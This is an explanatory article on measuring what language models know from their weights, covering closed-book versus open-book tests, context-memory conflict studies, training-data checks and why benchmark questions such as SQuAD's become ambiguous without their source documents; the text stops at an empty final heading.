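# Measuring what a language model knows from its weights: closed-book tests and questions that stand alone

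## What is parametric knowledge, and what is a closed-book test?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. When it answers a factual question, the answer can come from what it learned in training or from text supplied with the question. Parametric knowledge is the information a model can produce from its weights alone. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. The usual way to measure parametric knowledge is a closed-book test, in which the model gets a question and nothing to look the answer up in.

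An evaluator can ask a language model when Franklin D. Roosevelt was born and include an encyclopedia article about him in the input. She can instead give the model a search tool, so that it has to find such an article first, or she can supply only the question. The model may correctly answer "January 1882" every time, but only in the last case must the date come from its weights. With the article in the input, a model could copy the date even if Roosevelt's name had never appeared in its training data.

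The context is the text that a model receives with a question, such as the pasted article or a page of search results. The source document is the text that contains the fact, which here is the article. Retrieval means finding relevant text in an outside collection and adding it to the context. An open-book test puts the source document or retrieved text in the context, while a closed-book test withholds the source document and any search tool.

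A model that does well on a test with a search tool can do poorly on one without it. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, ran fifteen models through separate benchmarks, including one with a search tool and one with the question alone. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 73.2% with search and 30.6% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9% with search and 63.2% without it. The better choice between the two therefore depends on whether the product has a search tool. The comparison is rough, since each benchmark has its own questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, propose a cleaner comparison that gives a model the same questions with no retrieval, with offline retrieval and with online retrieval.

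### How a fact gets into the weights

Nobody enters facts into a language model one at a time. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model works through an enormous collection of text, and each step adjusts the weights so that the word that actually came next becomes more probable. For a text of words $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, training maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

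*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives the example of training on the sentence "The president of the United States in 2024 is Biden", which raises the probability of "Biden" after the preceding words. The model also answers a question by continuing a sequence of words, so answering draws on the same kind of conditional probability, $P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$.

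A language model learns only a little from reading a fact once. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented entities, including a government of Mars. At every training step, they measured the probability the model gave to key phrases from those passages. The probability jumped after each exposure and then fell as training moved on to other text, but repeated exposures added up. The jump was largest when the test repeated a training sentence exactly, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for a statement that combined several sentences.

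Test questions rarely repeat the wording of their source documents, so it matters whether a model can recall a fact when it is paraphrased. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) define knowledge as stored information that no longer depends on the form in which it appeared in training, and memorization as tied to a particular training text. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, such as James Frida Zhu, a native of Shanghai, and scored recall only on sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person. The models first learned which attribute values are common overall. Their performance then plateaued at the score of an ideal model with no information about specific individuals, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models began to link particular facts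 to particular names only after the plateau.

### Why the definition is about answers

Researchers mostly define parametric knowledge by behaviour, because a trained model contains no table of facts that an evaluator could read. Under this definition, a model has a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. Ye and colleagues call this the most common definition, and it goes back at least to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019).

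Petroni and colleagues wrote facts as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned each into a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the blank. Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words, and the main score was how often the right word came first. BERT-large, a network with 340 million parameters that Google had trained to fill in missing words, did best of the six models tested. It scored 32.3% on 34,039 facts from the Wikidata knowledge base. A conventional system that extracts facts from text scored 33.8%, but it was given sentences known to state the facts and generous help in matching names. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital.

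The team argued that such scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, because they had written only one sentence pattern per relation by hand and another might have worked better. That is a fair point about phrasing, but guessing can raise the scores. By their own baseline, a model that always gave the same answers for a relation could have scored up to 22.0% on the Wikidata facts.

Filling in one blank correctly is also a weak standard for knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and a reworded version of the same sentence with Hamburg. Under the 2019 protocol, one successful wording is enough. Other researchers require correct answers across paraphrases, or on facts that follow from the first. The strictest definition that Fierro and colleagues formalise also requires that the model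 hold no belief that contradicts the fact, a standard few people would meet for most of what they know. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) write in *Beyond Questions* that there is still no consensus on practical definitions, and they too use "knowledge" in the behavioural sense.

Researchers have tried to find facts inside the network without asking it questions, but the results are a reason not to define parametric knowledge by its location. One technique, causal tracing, garbles the subject of a sentence and then restores the network's internal states piece by piece to see which of them bring back the right answer. If it found where a fact is stored, editing the weights there should work best. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success, once the choice of layer was taken into account.

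More recent work suggests that a model may not store a fact in a single place. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed facts through the training of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model and tested each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a model that got a fact right in one format should also get it right in any other format it could already handle. In 47.9% of the testable cases, it failed to do so on time. They then searched other models for the components behind each combination of fact and format. In one OLMo-2 model, on facts about official languages, switching off the components for a single combination cut accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89%. It changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, by at most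 8%.

A model may encode a fact in its weights but fail to recall it when asked a particular question. A score from one question format therefore measures only what the model can produce in that format.

### The question alone

Petroni and colleagues had to phrase each fact as a sentence with a one-word blank. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, instead used ordinary questions, such as when Roosevelt was born, and named the task closed-book question answering. They compared the model to a student who must study everything before the exam and bring nothing into the room.

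Roberts and colleagues used T5, a model that Google had pretrained largely by deleting stretches of text and having the network restore them. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on examples of the task, in this case questions paired with short answers. The questions came from three existing datasets: Natural Questions and WebQuestions, built from queries people had typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA, from quiz leagues. These datasets come with matching documents or database entries, which the team did not use. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a gold answer, one that the dataset's makers accept, ignoring capitalization, articles and punctuation.

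| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (development set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5, 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| T5.1.1, about the same size, with the same extra training | 35.2 | 42.8 | 51.9 |
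| Best retrieval system in the comparison | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

Larger models scored higher on every dataset. The extra training, on Wikipedia sentences with a name or date blanked out, added almost nine points on TriviaQA. Blanking random stretches of the same sentences brought no significant gain, so what a model retains depends on the training task as well as the text. T5.1.1 serves as a control for the original T5's pretraining on reading comprehension. It was pretrained only on unlabelled text and did about as well.

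The best closed-book model scored slightly higher on WebQuestions than systems that could search for the answer, and about six points lower on the other two datasets. That was a strong result in 2020 for a model that couldn't look anything up.

Roberts and colleagues then read 150 of the Natural Questions answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, a check that benchmark papers often skip. Twenty were right but phrased differently from the gold answer, and another twenty were right but missing from the list of accepted answers. Seventeen were answers to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article the questioner had in mind, such as one about the latest version of Microsoft Office 2010. The remaining 93 were real errors. Dropping the unanswerable questions and crediting the correct answers gave an estimated accuracy of 57.8%, far above the official score,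 though the estimate is based on a small sample.

### Two requirements

The seventeen unanswerable questions are a small example of a general problem that *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) also addresses. The paper is about knowledge injection, which is further training meant to store the content of chosen documents in a model's weights. Its method is a form of continued pretraining, which is more next-word training of an already trained model on new text. To test the weights alone, the paper requires that the model not see the source documents at test time, so the questions must be unambiguous without them. The paper gives "Where was he born?" as an example of a question that fails this requirement.

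If a question asks "Where was he born?", the passage supplied with it both contains the birthplace and identifies "he". Withholding the passage is supposed to remove only the birthplace. If it also removes the man's identity, even a model that knows everything in the passage can't choose the right answer, and its failure is not evidence about what its weights store. A closed-book test therefore needs self-contained questions, such as "When was Franklin D. Roosevelt born?", whose meaning and correct answer are fixed without the source document.

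Yang and colleagues write the test as a pair, $(\mathcal{D}_{\text{source}}, \mathcal{Q}_{\text{test}})$. The source corpus, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{source}}$, contains the documents whose content the model is supposed to have learned; in their experiment, these are 265 articles and short books. The test queries, $\mathcal{Q}_{\text{test}}$, are about that corpus. In the closed-book condition the model answers each query $q$ in $\mathcal{Q}_{\text{test}}$ from $P(\text{answer} \mid q)$, and in the open-book condition from $P(\text{answer} \mid q, d)$, where $d$ is text from $\mathcal{D}_{\text{source}}$. The two conditions are comparable only if $q$ means the same thing in both. Because the queries are about a known corpus, they also work much better than a general quiz for testing the model before and after training on that corpus.

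The 2019 study had met the second requirement without stating it as a rule. Petroni and colleagues took 305 questions from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and chose only ones that made sense without the passage.

### Who needs the measurement

People who inject knowledge into a model need closed-book tests most directly, because an open-book score doesn't show whether the training stored anything. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), for example, trains a model on a stream of twenty facts and then checks which ones it can still recall. Others want to know how far to trust a model that is working without search. For them, Google DeepMind (2025) offers the question-alone part of the FACTS suite, which tests factual accuracy without external tools. Still others try to remove knowledge, for instance by unlearning, which is training meant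 to make a model lose chosen information. Elhelo and colleagues warn that an intervention aimed at one question format may leave the fact available in others. Ambiguous questions are a particular hazard in this work, because the experimenter hopes to see a wrong answer, and a model will give one to "Where was he born?" whether or not the removal succeeded.

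## Why must the document be withheld?

When the source document is in the context, a model may copy the right answer from it, recall the answer from its weights or combine information from both, and the score is the same in every case. For example, if an article about Franklin D. Roosevelt mentions only that he was born in the same year as James Joyce, a model that remembers Joyce's birth year can give the right year for Roosevelt.

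Asking the model where its answer came from doesn't establish whether it used its weights or the document. As *Context or Knowledge* (2026) discusses, the model might produce its report by looking at the document again or by judging whether the answer fits what it knows. Either way, the report wouldn't be a record of how it got the answer. Knowing what was in the training data isn't enough either, because a model may have trained on a passage and still take its answer from the copy in its context, as *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out.

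### The four cases

A fact may or may not be in the weights, and its source document may or may not be in the context. That gives four cases:

| | Source document in the context | Source document withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the weights | Right, from either source | Right, from the weights |
| Fact not in the weights | Right, from the document | Wrong, apart from lucky guesses |

The table assumes a model that reads well and can recall whatever it has stored. An open-book test covers only the left column, where the answers are right whether or not the model has learned the fact. A closed-book test covers the right column, where the answer depends on whether the model has learned it.

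Asking the same questions with and without the document shows a little more. If the model is right only with the document, the document probably supplied something it needed. If the model is right both times, its weights were enough for the closed-book answer, but the open-book answer could still have come from either the weights or the document.

Some arithmetic shows how poorly an open-book score tracks stored knowledge. Let $k$ be the share of facts that the model can recall and $r$ the share that it can find in the documents. If the two are independent and either one is enough for a right answer, open-book accuracy is

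$$A_{\text{open}} = 1 - (1 - r)(1 - k).$$

With $r = 0.95$, a model that knows none of the facts scores 95%, and a model that knows half of them scores 97.5%. Their closed-book scores would be 0% and 50%.

Real benchmarks have this problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, gave models the questions from three benchmarks meant to test retrieval, without the passages. GPT-5 correctly answered 50.0% of the questions from HotpotQA, 62.9% from 2WikiMultihopQA and 75.0% from QASC, a multiple-choice test. The team then replaced the people, places and other entities in the questions and passages with ones a model was unlikely to know. On HotpotQA, GPT-5's score fell from 50.0% to 1.4% without passages and from 83.8% to 43.2% with the right passages. Part of the second drop presumably occurred because the model could no longer rely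 on memory, but the altered passages may also be harder to follow. The HotpotQA sample had only 74 questions.

### Altering the document

In a conflict test, the evaluator changes the passage so that it gives a different answer from the one the model probably learned. If the model repeats the passage's answer, that suggests it used the context, whereas the original answer suggests it relied on its weights.

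Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built such tests automatically. For the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?", they changed a passage to state that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. The model still answered "Germany". They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then calculated a memorization ratio from the number of answers that kept to the original ("Germany") and the number that followed the altered passage ("Taiwan"):

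$$\text{memorization ratio} = \frac{\text{original answers}}{\text{original answers} + \text{substitute answers}}.$$

The ratio ignores answers that match neither, which were common.

The main model was a T5 fine-tuned on Natural Questions with retrieved passages. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions it had trained on. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% when the answer had also appeared as an answer in training and 1.5% when it had not. Larger models gave the original answer more often. On the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

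The team then added altered passages to the training data, and the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. This taught the model to follow the passage. It wasn't meant to erase facts, and the ratio doesn't measure whether it did. Retrieval quality also matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that models relied less on memory when the retrieved passages contained the answer more often.

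The selection of questions also has a gap because, for the reasons above, a right answer with the original passage doesn't show that the model ever knew the fact. A model with no remembered answer would naturally follow the altered passage, and the ratio would count this as the context overriding memory. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) similarly criticizes the ratio as uninformative for questions where the model may not know the original answer.

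### Which source prevails

A more recent study, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), shows how much the result depends on the instructions. It put a false one-sentence document before each of 100 questions from PopQA, a dataset of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, such as who directed a film. One version of the prompt told the model to use only the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

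| Model | Right with no document | Followed the false document when told to use only the document | Followed the false document when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 100% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 100% | 70.8% |

The closed-book scores come from a set of 450 questions, and the other two columns leave out answers that matched neither source. Each model had the same weights under both instructions, so a difference in stored knowledge can't explain the change. A conflict test measures which source the model follows under a particular prompt, not how much the model has stored.

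The test can reveal something about what a model has stored in its weights, but not reliably. In another part of the study, the prompt reminded each model of its own closed-book answer and then gave the false document. Llama 4 Maverick followed the document on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong closed-book and 56.6% of those it had got right, so its knowledge had some effect. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 98.3% and 98.2%, so those results don't show which facts it knew.

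Experiments on the networks' internal states support the same distinction. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, shifted a model's answers towards the context or towards memory by pushing its internal state along a single direction. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, changed only the stated authority of a claim. Swapping activations between high-authority and low-authority prompts reproduced 30% to 68% of the effect on which source the model used. Both interventions act on the model's state while it is running and leave its weights unchanged.

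The document must be withheld because telling the model to ignore it doesn't work well enough. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first collected facts that each model held consistently across several wordings. They then told the models to answer multiple-choice questions from their own knowledge with a passage in view. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its own knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. An evaluator who saw only the 33.7% would conclude that the model lacked most of these facts.

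Irrelevant text interferes too. *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi et al., 2025) counted a question as known if a model answered it correctly in at least seven of ten closed-book attempts. It then added an unhelpful passage and allowed the model to decline. Llama 3 70B declined to answer 43.3% of its known questions. A closed-book test should therefore leave the context empty rather than replace the source document with a random passage.

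### Checking against the training data

For most models, outsiders can't check whether a fact was in the training data. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) avoided this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining data is entirely public. That data is a version of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and contains about 97 million documents.

The team matched 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD to these documents. For each question, a keyword search returned the top 100 documents, and a program searched their text for the gold answer string. Many of the matches were coincidences. For example, the gold answer to "Love Yourself by Justin Bieber is about who?" is Rihanna, and one match was a page about Icelandic musicians who had worked with Rihanna. So a second language model, Qwen3-8B, read up to 256 words on either side of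 each match and judged whether the text answered the question.

A question is "supported" if at least one document passed both checks, and "unsupported" otherwise. String matching alone found a document for 73.9% of the Natural Questions items and 78.9% of the SQuAD items. After the model's check, those shares fell to 66.2% and 70.9%.

An unsupported label doesn't prove that the answer is missing from the training data, since the search looked at only 100 documents per question. But a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters got 0.8% of the unsupported Natural Questions items and 1.5% of the unsupported SQuAD items right in a closed-book test, so the labels seem mostly sound. Some of these questions, such as one about who won "last year's" college basketball title, would be unanswerable for any model.

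The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a gold answer exactly, for one model of each size. The training passage is a 200-word extract from a matching FineWeb-Edu document. The SQuAD passage is the one that comes with the question.

| Questions and context | 561 million parameters | 1.9 billion | 2.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, supported, closed-book | 0.4 | 19.6 | 25.0 |
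| Natural Questions, supported, training passage | 2.2 | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| SQuAD, supported, closed-book | 0.4 | 11.4 | 16.7 |
| SQuAD, supported, training passage | 2.1 | 46.5 | 51.2 |
| SQuAD, supported, SQuAD passage | 8.6 | 67.2 | 72.1 |
| SQuAD, unsupported, SQuAD passage | 6.9 | 55.4 | 61.0 |

Closed-book accuracy rises with model size, and a passage helps every model. The smallest model scores below 9% even when it is given a passage containing the answer. Gu and colleagues suggest that it is too small to memorize the facts, but it seems to be bad at answering questions in general, so its closed-book score reveals little about its knowledge. An open-book test is useful for checking whether a model can do the task at all.

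Even with the SQuAD passage in the context, the models did better on supported questions. Gu and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge complements supplied text. This holds for the final scores, but the passage raised accuracy by about as much in both groups. For the model with 1.9 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 67.2% on supported questions and from 1.5% to 55.4% on unsupported ones, gains of 55.8 and 53.9 points. The supported group led by about ten points without the passage and about twelve with it. The lead with the passage shrank to about five points when another language model graded the answers, replacing the exact-match test. The supported questions may also be easier for other reasons, such as covering more familiar topics.

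The number of matching documents mattered more. The team sorted supported questions into four groups, from 1–5 matching documents to 51 or more. For the two larger sizes, closed-book accuracy more than doubled from the rarest group to the most frequent. Accuracy with a passage also rose with frequency, but more slowly, especially on SQuAD. Giving the model a document therefore hides much of the difference between facts that appear often in its training data and facts that appear rarely. A test of the weights should show that difference.

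### Models trained without names

If closed-book tests measure what the weights contain, a model that never had the chance to learn the facts should fail them. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues trained such models in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026). Before pretraining, a program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, so the text still made sense, but the model couldn't connect its content to a real entity. The program left dates and numbers in place and missed an estimated 10% to 13% of names.

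For each of these models, the team trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same text with the names left in. They then fine-tuned both models on every benchmark, including LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test that Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019.

| Model, 2.5 billion words or word pieces of training text | LAMA, closed-book | SQuAD, closed-book | SQuAD, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
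| SmolLM-1.7B, standard | 34.7% | 33.4% | 55.9% |
| SmolLM-1.7B, names removed | 3.9% | 1.8% | 59.8% |
| LLaMA-3B, standard | 40.3% | 39.7% | 50.5% |
| LLaMA-3B, names removed | 3.8% | 1.9% | 53.9% |

When given a passage, the models without names scored slightly higher than the standard ones, so their low closed-book scores don't come from a general inability to answer questions. An evaluator who saw only the open-book scores would have ranked them first and could not have told that their weights held almost no knowledge.

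Cohen and colleagues also varied the share of detected names they replaced in training. Average closed-book accuracy on LAMA and SQuAD fell from 34.1% when they replaced none of the names to 20.9% at half, 9.0% at three quarters and 2.9% when they replaced all of them. Over the same range, average accuracy on factual tasks that supplied a passage rose from 43.1% to 48.1%.

The control has a flaw, because the team also removed the names from the test questions. Without a passage, nobody could say where PERSON74 was born, so part of the collapse would happen whatever the weights contained. The paper also lists a closed-book score of 2.9% with the names left in the questions, the same as with the names removed, and the accompanying text discusses only the tests with a passage. A cleaner control would put the natural questions to both models and compare their closed-book scores.

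### How text gets into a closed-book test

Withholding the source document isn't enough if the model can get the answer another way, most obviously through a search tool left on by mistake. Models that can choose whether to search often do so for only some questions, so the score mixes answers from the weights with answers from search. When Cohen and colleagues gave their standard model a search tool, it used the tool on 41% of Natural Questions items and 38% of TriviaQA items. An evaluator should disable every tool, log all calls and discard any run that contains one. A few questions about events after training ended are a useful extra check, since a model without search should get them wrong.

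A model can also get answers from earlier questions and replies in the same conversation. Jeripity Venkata guarded against this by starting a new session for each question and leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message.

Worked examples can also reveal answers, and they are easier to overlook. Evaluators often put a few solved questions in the prompt to show the expected format, as Kim and colleagues did. An example may state a fact that a test question asks about, or its answer may also be the answer to a test question. Longpre and colleagues separated answers that had occurred in training from those that hadn't. Evaluators can likewise score test questions separately according to whether their answers appear in the examples. Writing examples about invented subjects is simpler. Running the test once without examples shows whether they make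 a difference.

Answer options put the right answer in the context, so the model can recognise it or guess instead of producing it. QASC questions have eight options, so random guessing scores about 12.5%. After Liu and colleagues swapped the entities, GPT-5 still scored 14.0% on QASC without passages, compared with 1.4% on HotpotQA, which has no options. Asking the same questions without the options and comparing the scores would check for this effect.

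Two more checks help with all of these routes. The evaluator can save the complete input for every question and search it for the gold answer. Somebody has to read the hits, as in NanoKnow, because some will be coincidences. The search will also miss reworded answers. The evaluator can also mix in questions about things that don't exist. In one of their altered questions, Liu and colleagues asked for the nationality of the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony, a made-up band, and without the passage the model answered "Unknown". If a model gets many such questions right in a closed-book test, the answers are coming from somewhere other than its weights.

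## Which questions become ambiguous without their document?

"Where was he born?" is ambiguous without its passage because "he" could be any man. Pronouns are the easiest sign of this problem to look for, but many questions without pronouns have it too. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017) gives an example from the SQuAD dataset: "What was the first step in the reforms?" Only the word "the" before "reforms" shows that the question's writer meant particular reforms.

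Names can be ambiguous in the same way. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model judge whether a quiz question makes sense without its source document. "What year did Smith join the company?" counts as dependent because Smith is a common surname and "the company" could be any company. A question counts as self-contained if a knowledgeable person or a web search could identify its subject exactly. A third label covers borderline cases, such as a question about a council whose name is so generic that the reader would have to know the country.

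Some questions refer explicitly to their document. A filter in *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on physics problems, rejects any question that contains phrases such as "this paper", "the author" or "in our experiment". The filter also requires each question to contain all the background a reader needs, because a list of phrases would miss questions like "Where was he born?"

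Questions can also leave out a time or place that the document supplies. "Who was the president?", an example from Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), gives neither a country nor a year. A reader with an article about the United States in 1943 wouldn't notice that either was missing.

### Why a third of SQuAD needs its article

Clark and Gardner wanted to test a system that searches a whole article for an answer. They doubted that SQuAD's questions suited this, because each had been written for a single paragraph, so they labelled 500 random training questions by hand. A reader could understand 67.4% of them from the question alone. Another 22.6%, such as "What individual is the school named after?" from the article "Harvard University", made sense only with the article's title. The remaining 10%, like the question about the reforms, needed the paragraph.

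Many questions need the title because SQuAD questions are often about the subject of the article. Adding the title would make most of the ambiguous questions clear, but an ordinary closed-book test supplies neither title nor paragraph, so about a third of the questions have no clear meaning. With 500 questions, the sampling error on that third is about four percentage points. A smaller count in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) gave a similar result, with two people judging 69% of 100 SQuAD questions to be answerable without the passage.

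The way SQuAD was made explains the result. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) split 536 Wikipedia articles into 23,215 paragraphs and paid crowdworkers to write questions about them. Workers saw one paragraph at a time and had about four minutes to write up to five questions and highlight each answer in the text. They were encouraged to ask hard questions and told to avoid the paragraph's own words, and they could not copy and paste. Someone with the Harvard article on the screen has no reason to write "Harvard University" instead of "the school". Telling workers to avoid the paragraph's wording may have made such vague references more common.

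The later checks couldn't catch the problem either. Other workers answered the development and test questions again, but they also had the paragraphs in front of them. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 6.1% of a sample of 192 questions "ambiguous", meaning that they disagreed with the worker's answer or that there was more than one answer even with the passage in view. One example is a question about "the main goal of criminal punishment", where the passage only calls deterrence and incapacitation "a major goal". "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" appears in the same analysis as an example of different sentence structure, and the passage makes it obvious which faculty is meant.

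This ambiguity became a defect only when researchers reused the questions for purposes other than testing reading. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) took SQuAD's development questions without their paragraphs and had a system look for the answers in more than five million Wikipedia articles. A closed-book test also removes access to those articles.

### Complete questions with several right answers

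The question about the reforms has lost its referent, the thing its words point to. Other questions name everything they are about but still have more than one right answer. One person asked Google "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Either date shows some knowledge of the film, but a test with one gold answer would mark one of them wrong.

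A careful reader can usually tell from the question alone that a referent is missing. Multiple answers are harder to spot, because they often become apparent only when someone looks up the answer. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to identify ambiguous questions from their wording. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common label.

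Their dataset covers 14,042 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without the passages. Crowdworkers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they wrote a minimally changed version of the question for each answer, such as "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out in cinemas?" Two workers did this independently for each development and test question, and a third reviewed their answers unless the two sets already matched. A single worker handled each training question, and nobody reviewed the result.

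Workers found several answers for 51% of the development questions, 56% of the test questions and 47% of the training questions. The training figure is probably lower because one person misses more answers than two people do. The table shows what was unclear in a random sample of 100 development questions. Some questions fall into more than one category.

| What is unclear | Share | Question | Possible answers |
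|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | In which season of *Grey's Anatomy* do Meredith and Derek marry? | Season 5 informally, season 7 legally |
| Which property | 27% | How many episodes does season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* have? | 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does the American football player Clay Matthews have? | 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr., 91.5 for Clay Matthews III |
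| What type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | The group Hillsong Live, or its lead singer Brooke Ligertwood |
| What time | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | A different date for each season |
| Which of two questions | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill and Victor Hope |

The high share of ambiguous questions, over half, partly reflects how hard the workers looked for them. Before review, two workers' lists of answers to the same question often differed, with an average agreement of 60.8 on a scale where 100 means identical lists. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) mostly avoided the AmbigQA data in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* because, they argue, the workers applied inconsistent standards and listing every answer Wikipedia supports counts very fine distinctions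 as ambiguity. One of the questions asks when the First World War broke out, which could mean politically or militarily, though most people would be content with 1914. The AmbigQA figure is best read as the share of questions for which a diligent searcher can find a second defensible answer.

Huang and colleagues used a language model to label questions in four other samples as fully specified or underspecified. It marked 15.9% of TriviaQA questions as underspecified and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that need several facts. These numbers are rough too, since the model's labels matched the experts' on only 77% of a checked set. The explanations it gives for its labels are sometimes poor. For example, it marked a question about the disease that killed Franz Liszt's father as underspecified because historians dispute the cause of death. That dispute makes the answer uncertain,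 but the question is still clear.

Questions written by a program have similar gaps. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) classed 59% of the questions in one benchmark about pictures and 47% in another as ambiguous. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could mean height or diameter. The paper attributes the ambiguity mainly to templates and automatic conversion from databases, which drop the words that would have made the meaning clear.

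### Unstated time and place

The right answer to some questions depends on when or where someone asks them. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) collects such questions. For "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?", the answer is "1st" in Tokyo and "3rd" in Shanghai. For "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?", the answer was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014.

To build the dataset, crowdworkers first marked which questions from four existing datasets had answers that depended on the date. Questions that depended on place were scarce because earlier annotators had often thrown them out as ambiguous, so Zhang and Choi made new ones by deleting place names from NQ-Open questions. For date-dependent questions, workers then wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one, and when each began and ended. For place-dependent questions, they supplied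 answers for up to two more locations. Other workers checked the development and test answers. By this method, roughly 16.5% of NQ-Open questions depended on time or place.

The closed-book model in the study was BART-large, a small model by today's standards, fine-tuned on NQ-Open. When the question didn't name the place, the model gave the answer for the intended place 7.1% of the time. Its answer was right for at least one of the recorded places 25.1% of the time, so most of these answers were for the wrong place. Naming the place in the question raised accuracy for the intended place from 7.1% to 14.5%.

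Adding a date lowered accuracy from 16.2% to 14.5% on a mix of time-dependent and unchanging questions. On the unchanging questions alone, whose answers don't depend on the date, accuracy fell from 27.2% to 19.5%. Extra words can apparently make a fact harder for a model to recall even when they make the question clearer. Fine-tuning on questions with dates recovered most of the loss.

Zhang and Choi argue that researchers should treat this kind of dependence separately from ambiguity in the wording, since people usually take a question to be about the present and their own location. That is sensible for conversation, but a question in a test file has no speaker. Unless the evaluator adds a date and a place, the model has to rely on whatever was common in its training data. The models in the study tended to answer as if the questioner lived in the United States or India, although the test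 had only 42 questions about the United States and 20 about India.

The date also affects which answer counts as correct. BART's pretraining data ended in February 2019, and Zhang and Choi marked its answers against the facts of February 2021. It scored 28.8% on questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018 and 5.3% on those whose answers had changed. Some answers marked wrong in the second group may have been correct when the training data was collected. Naming the year in the question would distinguish a model that knows the old fact from one that knows neither the old fact nor the new one.

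### Do models notice?

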